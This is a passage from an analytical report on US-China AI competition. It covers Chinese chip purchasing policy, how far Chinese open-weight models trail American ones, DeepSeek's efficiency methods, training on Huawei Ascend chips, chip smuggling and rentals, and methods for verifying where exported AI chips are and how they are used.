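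The strongest point in favour of lost trust is that Beijing had wanted independence for years, yet let Nvidia reach a 95 percent share of China's AI chip market. It began to ration purchases only after Washington had shown that it would cut them off. But a wish to protect domestic industry could also explain the delay. A government has to wait until its own industry makes something customers can use. There were few domestic alternatives in 2021, and Huawei produced usable chips in large volumes only in 2024 and 2025. Because the bans and Huawei's progress came in the same period, the timing cannot separate the two explanations.

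These explanations also overlap more than their supporters suggest, because Beijing could have wanted independence all along and wanted it more urgently after the bans. Bresnick defends the controls, but he makes an argument about lost trust when he says that China knows Washington could restrict chips again at any time and that "a temporary pause does not change that expectation".

Beijing limited purchases of H200s, but Chinese companies still wanted them. Some bought what the government allowed, and others paid very high prices on the grey market. Firms that had lost all faith in American supply should have been reluctant to buy H200s even with permission, so their purchases weaken the CSIS paper's claim that the threat of a cut-off gave firms their own reason to switch. They do not refute the claim, because a company short of compute will buy any chip available while still preparing its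 software for Huawei's chips.

Several kinds of evidence would help tell the explanations apart:

- **Official documents.** Plans from before 2019 to limit purchases of foreign AI chips, once Chinese ones were good enough, would support Bresnick. Orders that officials drafted in response to a particular American ban would support the other side.
- **Products that Washington never restricted.** If Beijing forces buyers to replace these just as quickly, the bans probably explain little.
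- **The timing of import approvals.** If Beijing mainly wants to protect its industry, it should approve more imports when Huawei falls short and fewer when Huawei catches up. If it mainly fears a cut-off, its approvals should follow American policy more closely.
- **A commitment that is hard to reverse.** A long-term American supply guarantee written into law would show whether lost trust was the obstacle. Congress is moving in the opposite direction.

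The reopening alone cannot supply this evidence, because it involves one buyer country with no comparison group and lasted less than a year for the H200. Tang and Tran also raise the possibility that Beijing held back approvals as leverage in its wider dispute with Washington, which would not fit either explanation neatly. Chinese experts quoted in *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, predict that tighter controls could bring more homegrown innovation. They may be right, but innovation also continued under looser controls.

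On either account, selling China more chips now would do little to stop it from building its own, because Beijing either never meant to remain dependent or now considers it too risky. The two accounts differ on whether the first bans were a mistake, which affects what Washington should do about technologies it has not yet withheld.

### Huawei's attempts to sell abroad

Huawei has also explored markets abroad, including Malaysia and Egypt, and leads a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI hardware and software, according to The Straits Times. Exports would be a better test of its chips than sales at home, because foreign buyers do not have to follow Beijing's purchasing rules.

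China does not yet make enough AI chips to meet its export ambitions. Every chip it exports leaves a Chinese customer waiting, so large sales abroad before 2028 would make sense only if Beijing valued the influence more than the compute. American pressure is another obstacle. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules.

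American rules could also help Huawei find customers. The new licence requirement for Malaysia makes suppliers that don't need American permission more attractive there. A Malaysian data centre full of Huawei's Ascend chips would add compute outside China that no American company had sold, and Huawei would hold the sales records. Malaysia would still not have an independent track, because it would rely on China for chips, repairs and software updates.

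## Chinese AI models: efficiency gains and the remaining gap

Since 2022, the United States has received 72 percent of the world's new AI compute and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese models are much closer to American ones in capability than those shares suggest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on 3 December 2026 using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

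Kimi K3.1 Pro is an "open-weight" model, which means Moonshot has published its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and anyone can download and run it. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, so researchers often treat the gap between open and closed models as the gap between the two countries. The match is imperfect, since the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

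The real gap may be wider than the index suggests. Chinese developers may also get more out of each chip, or use a lot of compute from chips made outside China. Critics of the controls tend to stress efficiency, because it would mean that Chinese developers have learned from scarcity to manage without American chips.

### How many months behind

Raschka measures a model's lag as the number of days from when a public closed model first matched its score to when its weights came out. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. But according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, paying customers could use the model from 23 October, when the lag was 52 days. By December it had reached 93 days, because any such lag grows by a day each day until the next Chinese release.

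Other measures use different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, some of them not public. Two other estimates cover only cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry wrote *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* for Epoch AI. The Chinese company Z.ai makes the GLM models in the table.

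| Measured by | Model | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 at release, 3 by December |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |

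DeepSeek V4 Pro is two months behind by one measure and eight by another. CAISI assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. On its published scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 12.5 times the odds. On a task that GPT-5.5 would solve four times in five, V4 Pro would succeed about one time in four.

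That average hides large differences between tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78, and on hacking challenges they scored 32 and 71 percent respectively.

Public benchmarks make the gap look small, partly because their questions can end up in training data and developers can prepare models for them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Older tests also become too easy to separate the best models. On the set that SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* used for models of 2023 and 2024, Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but DeepSeek-V3 later scored 94.1 against 95.5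 for GPT-4o, which left little room for a better closed model to show its lead. CAISI is part of a government that wants an American lead, but it fixed its list of benchmarks before testing, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. Eight months therefore seems a better estimate than two for V4 Pro.

Assessments of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, diverged in the same way. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a different skill, hacking, and found K3 significantly below the latest frontier models.

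A poor hacking score can also reflect a developer's choice. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. Cybersecurity is also not always the weak spot. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a December 2025 model overall but a more recent one, from February 2026, in cybersecurity.

The measures also show different trends. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, while AISI found that the cybersecurity gap had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025.

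### Models that American companies hold back

All of these figures date a capability from a model's release, but Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose an American company releases a model four months after finishing it. Three months later, a Chinese company releases an equal model that it finished one month before release. The public gap is three months, but the gap between the finished models is six (3 + 4 − 1). These holding times are invented, and outsiders rarely know the real ones.

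In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis, that within five months GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had similar abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reason to portray Z.ai's model as dangerous, although by making the comparison Anthropic also concedes how quickly Z.ai caught up.

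Unreleased models matter most for the question of who leads, because a company can use its best model for its own research long before a rival can study it. They matter less for a fixed ability such as hacking, because a head start of five or even ten months gives defenders only some time to repair software.

### How DeepSeek-V3 economised on compute

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is now old, but it remains the standard example of Chinese efficiency. DeepSeek's technical report describes the model's methods in unusual detail. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, whose weights are also called parameters.

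V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design. Most of its layers contain 257 small networks called experts. One expert processes every token, and a router picks eight of the other 256 based on the token. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5 percent, on any one token. This lets it store a great deal of knowledge while limiting the computation per token.

The model also needs less memory while it generates text. A language model keeps a record of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. With V3's 128 attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another), a conventional design would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores a compressed record of 576 numbers, a 57-fold reduction, so each chip can serve more users with the same memory.

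Finally, DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H800 can do twice as many 8-bit multiplications per second as 16-bit ones, but 8 bits can express only 256 values, so rounding errors build up. To limit these errors, DeepSeek rescaled small blocks of numbers separately and kept the running sums at higher precision. In its trials, training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit numbers.

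Anyone can estimate the arithmetic in V3's main training run from its published size. Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek reported using 2.664 million H800-hours for this run. At that total, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, which is 17 percent of the H800's peak on 8-bit numbers and 35 percent of its peak on 16-bit numbers. Large training runs commonly achieve similar rates, so the reported chip-hours are plausible. The run would have taken 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s.

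The famous cost of $5.6 million comes from multiplying all of V3's reported chip-hours, including those for some later stages, by a rental price of $2 an hour. The figure excludes staff and earlier experiments, as DeepSeek stated. The experiments are a serious omission because a final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute a developer uses for a model (Cunningham 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*).

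### Did scarcity cause the gains?

Part of DeepSeek's engineering was certainly a response to the controls. Nvidia had slowed the links between H800 chips to satisfy the 2022 rules, and DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model sends a lot of data between chips. DeepSeek therefore let each token use experts on at most four machines, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip to manage the traffic. A developer with unrestricted H100s would have had less reason to do either.

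The larger ideas DeepSeek used came from places where chips were plentiful. Google researchers published a language model with a mixture of experts in 2017 and a way to shrink the attention cache in 2019. Nvidia, Arm and Intel proposed 8-bit number formats for AI in 2022. DeepSeek improved these ideas and combined them in one large model, which was a considerable achievement, but the export controls did not force it to invent them.

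Laboratories with ample compute also have good reason to use it efficiently. A method that saves 10 percent is worth ten times as much to a company whose computing bill is ten times as large. This is Acemoglu's market size effect, which works against the price effect of scarcity. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of that period came before the controls, and much of the progress was American.

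In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that V3's low training cost was roughly in line with this trend. Amodei supports the controls and competes with DeepSeek, but later evidence is consistent with his argument. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model it chose for its similar ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. These are selling prices, which depend on profit margins as well as efficiency, but they do not suggest that Chinese developers have ways to save compute that American developers lack.

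A proper test of whether the controls sped up progress would track efficiency in Chinese and American laboratories from before the controls until now. Outsiders cannot do this because the leading American companies no longer publish the size of their models or how much text they train them on. The available evidence suggests that the controls influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on, and perhaps how hard they worked, but it does not suggest that the controls made progress faster there than elsewhere.

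Even if a chip shortage led to a more efficient method, the method would also spread to companies with plenty of chips. DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies can use them. If a technique doubles what each chip can do, a company with 10,000 chips gains the equivalent of another 10,000 and one with 100,000 gains another 100,000, so the larger company still has ten times as much computing power.

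As with Huawei's output, a large ratio between two developers' compute can mean a fairly short lag. Suppose the effective compute behind the leading models grows twelvefold a year, about fourfold from more chips and threefold from better methods. A developer with the same methods and a tenth of the chips would then be about 11 months behind (ln 10 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years). Most of the measured lags are even shorter, which this calculation does not explain.

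Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, also finds this surprising because he had expected the closed models' lead to grow with their advantage in compute, as quoted in 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models, mid-2026*. He adds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. In his original article, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he suggests that closed laboratories may yet pull ahead by training on feedback from their users.

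### Models trained on Chinese chips

Several Chinese developers have trained large models without Nvidia chips. China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, trained an early version of its TeleChat model on 640 Nvidia A100s, then moved to a Shanghai data centre with up to 8,000 Ascend chips, according to *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). It later trained models with about a trillion parameters on Ascend clusters, according to *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025). Huawei described two large models in *Pangu Ultra* (2025) and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). The delivery company Meituan did the largest run. According to its *LongCat-2.0*, the whole run used clusters of specialised AI chips, which the company has described as domestic without naming their maker.

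| Model | Developer | Chips used in training | Developer's account of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, April 2025 | Huawei | About 8,000 Ascend | Competitive with DeepSeek-R1 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, May 2025 | Huawei | About 6,000 Ascend | Comparable to DeepSeek-R1 |
| TeleChat2 series, July 2025 | China Telecom | Up to 8,000 Ascend | Best model ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini |
| LongCat-2.0, 2026 | Meituan | Over 50,000 Chinese chips | No rollbacks or unrecoverable failures in training |

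These results were respectable but late. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in January 2025. If Pangu Ultra MoE matched R1 in May, as Huawei's own testing found, it was about eight months behind. China Telecom claimed to have beaten GPT-4o more than a year after that model's release.

LongCat-2.0 is the strongest evidence that Chinese chips can support a very large training run. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion per token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. The rule of six gives 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as for DeepSeek-V3. Cunningham estimates that the run would have taken 50,000 chips about 33 days at 30 percent of peak performance, the efficiency Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE. Meituan has not published the actual duration or efficiency. According to gmagazine, Meituan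 reports that LongCat solved 59.5 percent of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks. In independent tests, it scored near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, so it is well short of the frontier.

LongCat's chips may also have been partly made outside China. Meituan disclosed that they had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's 910C and 950, so Cunningham thinks they were probably 910Bs or something similar. Huawei got most of the silicon for its 2024 chips from TSMC and its high-bandwidth memory from abroad. If LongCat was trained on such chips, it shows that Chinese chip designs and software can support a large training run, but not that a country relying only on its own factories could do it.

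DeepSeek V4 does not belong on this list, because nobody has shown that its pre-training used Huawei's Ascend chips. Headlines often link V4 with Huawei, and DeepSeek did optimise it to run on Ascend. Reuters also reported that some of the training used Huawei's chips, but that could mean post-training, when developers refine a model with examples, practice tasks and feedback, rather than pre-training, when it learns from trillions of tokens. Running on Ascend is not evidence that V4 was trained there, since the model also runs on Nvidia chips. CAISI ran it on the H200 and B200.

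Huawei's chips are much better at running models than at training them. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does the work of about three Ascend 950DTs when running a model, but of eight to ten when training one. Training needs more raw arithmetic, and all the chips must keep exchanging updates, so one slow machine can hold up thousands. Much of post-training is closer to running a model, because it consists largely of having the model attempt tasks and scoring the attempts. In a leaked Q&A with investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that this would be enough to serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training.

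Huawei should make enough of its newer Ascend chips in 2026 for a developer to train something like Kimi K3 entirely on them, if their owners can spare them from serving customers. Moonshot has not published how much text it used to train K3, but if it used 35 trillion tokens, as LongCat did, training K3's 104 billion active parameters would take about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, at six per parameter per token. Cunningham, who uses a slightly higher figure, estimates that this would take 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146 days, compared with about five days on 50,000 GB300s. Including experiments, a K3-scale project would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends for much of a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, which should be enough for one or two such projects.

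So far the leading developers have not chosen this route. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this to the software for Chinese chips, which it describes as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. It predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

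### Imported chips, rented chips and borrowed answers

Much of China's compute still comes from abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but that figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million H100-equivalents.

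At the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, 10,000 H100s, equal to half a percent of China's stock, could do K3's estimated 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations in about 74 days. National totals are therefore a poor guide to whether a country can train one strong model. They matter more for how many experiments its developers can run first, how many companies can compete and how many customers they can serve afterwards.

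Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, written before the November 2026 rule, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, notes that no caps applied to such rentals, even of Nvidia's newest chips, and that cloud companies do not publish the amounts. Rented compute could thus be a minor supplement or a large part of what the best Chinese laboratories use. (What the landlords themselves can learn from it is a question about visibility.)

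Developers can also save compute through distillation. They collect a stronger model's answers to many prompts and train their own model to give similar ones, without first having to discover how to produce them. OpenAI, which sells competing models, said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic, also a competitor, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

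If each exchange held 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them would contain 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of LongCat's pre-training data. Distillation cannot replace pre-training. It is far more useful in post-training, where a small number of good examples can change how a model behaves. The latest Chinese gains came from post-training. Z.ai stated that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Maier describes K3.1 Pro as a similar refinement of K3, with much more reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Neither account proves distillation, because a developer can also improve a model with its own practice tasks.

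Distillation would fit the pattern of the gap rather well. A developer can copy another model's answers only after that model is available, so it trails by a few months and does best on familiar kinds of task. The same pattern would appear if Chinese developers were good at practising for public benchmarks. The use of foreign chips is the better-documented explanation, and it weakens the claim that Chinese models already form an independent track.

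### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

Chinese developers complain about a shortage of compute. Liang said in a 2024 interview that money had never been a problem for DeepSeek, but the ban on advanced chips was. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (January 2026) described a more sober mood in the industry. That month Lin Junyang, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Lin said that OpenAI could devote vast compute to next-generation research, while his team used most of its compute to meet customers' demands.

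Moonshot's experience supports him. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own chips. Openness is therefore partly a way to cope with a shortage of computing capacity, and it might become less attractive to a company that could serve all its customers itself.

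Developers have an interest in making such complaints. They may hope for subsidies, import permits or a larger allocation from Huawei, and claiming a shortage makes their models look more impressive. But turning away paying customers loses revenue, so Moonshot's shortage was probably real.

The November 2026 rule on remote access may widen the gap. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. If so, the developer of China's best open model depends heavily on rented foreign compute. Slower releases would also widen the gap even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last one. Moonshot's latest model would be six months old on average with yearly releases, compared with three months old with releases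 every six months, so the slower schedule alone would add about three months to its average lag.

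## What outsiders can see of China's computing power

Chinese developers run their models on chips that they imported, smuggled, rented abroad or bought from Chinese makers, and outsiders can learn different things about each kind. Outsiders see less of Chinese-made chips than of imported ones, as people who worry about compute controls assume, but they mainly lose the record of who bought how many. Large data centres remain visible from space whoever made the chips inside, and outsiders rarely knew what chips in China were computing, even when the chips were imported. Outsiders can learn most about rented chips, because a foreign company owns those and keeps the logs.

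### Owner, place and use

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) distinguishes three things an official or exporter might verify: whether a chip is still in an authorised location, whether its user is legitimate, and whether the use is permitted. It rates ten methods by how hard each is to evade. Physical inspections, timed location checks and random requests to send back a particular chip within a day or two all check location, and all rate "high". No method for checking users or uses rates above "medium". These ratings are judgements rather than test results, but the order makes sense because an inspector counting chips cannot see what they have been used to compute.

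Most of these methods need the chip owner's cooperation, and in China an American inspector also needs the government's. Without Chinese consent, outsiders have to rely on sellers' records, satellite images, published documents and leaks.

### Chips sold openly

Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, and analysts can estimate the number from its accounts. It knows less about where the chips end up, because it often sells to server builders such as Dell or to distributors, who supply a large network of small resellers. Exporters must report each shipment to the US government electronically, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can read these reports, but the public cannot. Added together, the reports show what a buyer has received over the years, but not what it still has.

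Before a sale, the exporter is supposed to collect the customer's name, address, owners and intended use, and compare them with the Entity List and similar lists. BIS guidance requires it to investigate "red flags", such as an order that does not fit the customer's business, and forbids it to avoid learning inconvenient facts. Once a reseller owns the chips, however, Nvidia is not liable for where they go unless it knew of a plan to divert them. Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to trace ownership more thoroughly in risky cases, using commercial databases of company records. They concede that such a check cannot monitor what happens after export.

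Researchers outside government have to piece together who owns AI chips, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use its figures in *How to Catch a GPU* to report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They attribute 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. They call these units chips, but the numbers are almost certainly H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI has put the world's computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents and China's share of it at the same 5.5 percent.

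Epoch AI treats all Chinese owners as a single group, so China's 1.12 million falls in the untraced part. The public has a rough national total but does not know how much of it belongs to Alibaba, ByteDance or a military laboratory. Nvidia and BIS presumably know more about the first buyers.

These records contain little information about how the chips are used. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. The H200 conditions on remote users go further, but they cover few chips so far.

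### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A timed location check can show that a chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server, because no signal travels faster than light. The server, whose location is known, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip uses a secret key built into its hardware to reply, which proves which chip is replying. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal had 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most about 400 kilometres from the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because network delays can also slow it down.

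Engineers have already built a rudimentary location check for the H100, and Nvidia is developing one for its newer Blackwell chips. According to CSIS, the software on the chip would cost under $1 million and the 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is little for a company of Nvidia's size. But the check cannot track a chip that is packed in a crate or stored in a warehouse. CSIS also notes that many data centres restrict or cut their connection to the internet, and that large operators leave some chips switched off, so a chip's failure to respond is not evidence of smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald, who favour the method, grant that a capable adversary could deceive it.

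The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would oblige the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The original bill set a deadline of 180 days for location checks, while the committee's version allows a year and lets the department choose between several mechanisms. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that one of these is a "periodic" audit at the buyer's site. The bill could therefore become law without any chip reporting its location. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that audits have to be random or at very short notice to be useful.

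The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Foster's account is easy to believe because Nvidia is already building the technology. In mid-November 2026 the Senate was considering whether to include the bill and two other chip-security measures in the annual defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

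Requiring American chips to be tracked could also drive Chinese buyers away from them, leaving fewer in China to track. When China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20, it cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their users' location. CSIS expects Beijing to present any tracking requirement as a reason to buy Chinese chips.

### Smuggled chips

Some banned American chips still reach China, without a sales record that names the real buyer. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains how the group reached that estimate and why the range is so wide.

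Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, but other cases have surely escaped notice. Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling comes to light, with a middle guess of 25 percent. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips a typical dealer sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. That agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend heavily on what journalists happened to find.

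Other researchers have made similar estimates. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI took part of its method from the think tank and ChinaTalk started from the think tank's 2024 figure.

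Customs data provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A sixfold gap is rare, although national trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.

Records that name a buyer cover only a small part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government procurement records for July 2025 to January 2026 and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips at universities and research institutes. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, in three years of Southeast Asian trade data. That is less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

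Intelligence agencies probably see more. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee on competition with China, cites a February 2026 Reuters report. In it, a senior American official said that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips despite the US export ban, "likely clustered at its data center in Inner Mongolia". In that case the US government apparently knew who owned the chips, where they probably were and something about how they were used.

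Smuggling grew as the rules tightened. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power rose from the equivalent of 159,000 H100s in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, and the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips entered China during the three-month halt in H20 sales. All the H20s that Nvidia sold legally before that halt had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, a third of Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling. The controls made part of China's computing power harder to see but kept the total down, because without them Nvidia would have recorded the sale of the smuggled chips and also sold China many more.

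### Chips rented abroad

When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia or Japan, a foreign company owns them and knows where they are, and the host government can inspect them without asking Beijing. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The House committee cites a report that ByteDance was using about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so ByteDance's B200s are equivalent to roughly 90,000 H100s.

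The landlord also learns something about use. It has to know how many chips each customer occupied and for how long, or it could not send a bill. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors turn these records into a total:

operations = peak speed of one chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds × number of chips.

Each of Tencent's 15,000 B200s has a peak of about 4.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they all ran for 30 days at 17 percent of that peak, the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, they would perform about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, one and a half times the estimate for training Kimi K3. An auditor would learn that the customer had used enough compute in a month to train a leading Chinese model. The auditor could not tell from the total alone whether the customer had trained one, because answering millions of users' questions could use just as much.

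Nobody outside the industry seems to have added these records up. Cloud companies publish no total for their Chinese customers, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* identifies no company that gives one to the US government. The United States and its partners can compel the companies that hold this information to produce it, but nobody outside China can compel a data centre in Inner Mongolia to do the same.

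### Chips made in China

According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated performance and excluding smuggled chips. Outsiders have no sales ledger for Huawei's chips, but some information about China's data centres is available. By mid-2024 a research institute close to the government had counted more than 250 AI data centres built or announced, and Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identified 856 organisations involved in building them. TechNode (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek's planned 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would go to Inner Mongolia and run models for users, with no current plan to train on them. That report gives the owner, location and use of one very large order, but it describes only a plan and relies on unnamed industry sources.

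Such sources leave gaps. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, and it left China out of a chart of planned clusters for lack of information. ChinaTalk has tried to fill the gaps by estimating the national total in two ways. The first estimate, based on chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling reports and estimated cloud rentals, was 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The second, based on the workload of Chinese AI services, was 2.8 million, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The close match is weak evidence that the totals are right, because the second estimate was published a day after the first and its author describes it as largely guesswork.

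#### The Horinger campus

The most detailed public study of a Chinese-made cluster is *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which examines Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Working from commercial satellite photographs and public documents, Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on and around each building and worked out from their type, size and number how much heat they could remove. They used that as a guide to how much power the computers inside could draw, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the building has to remove.

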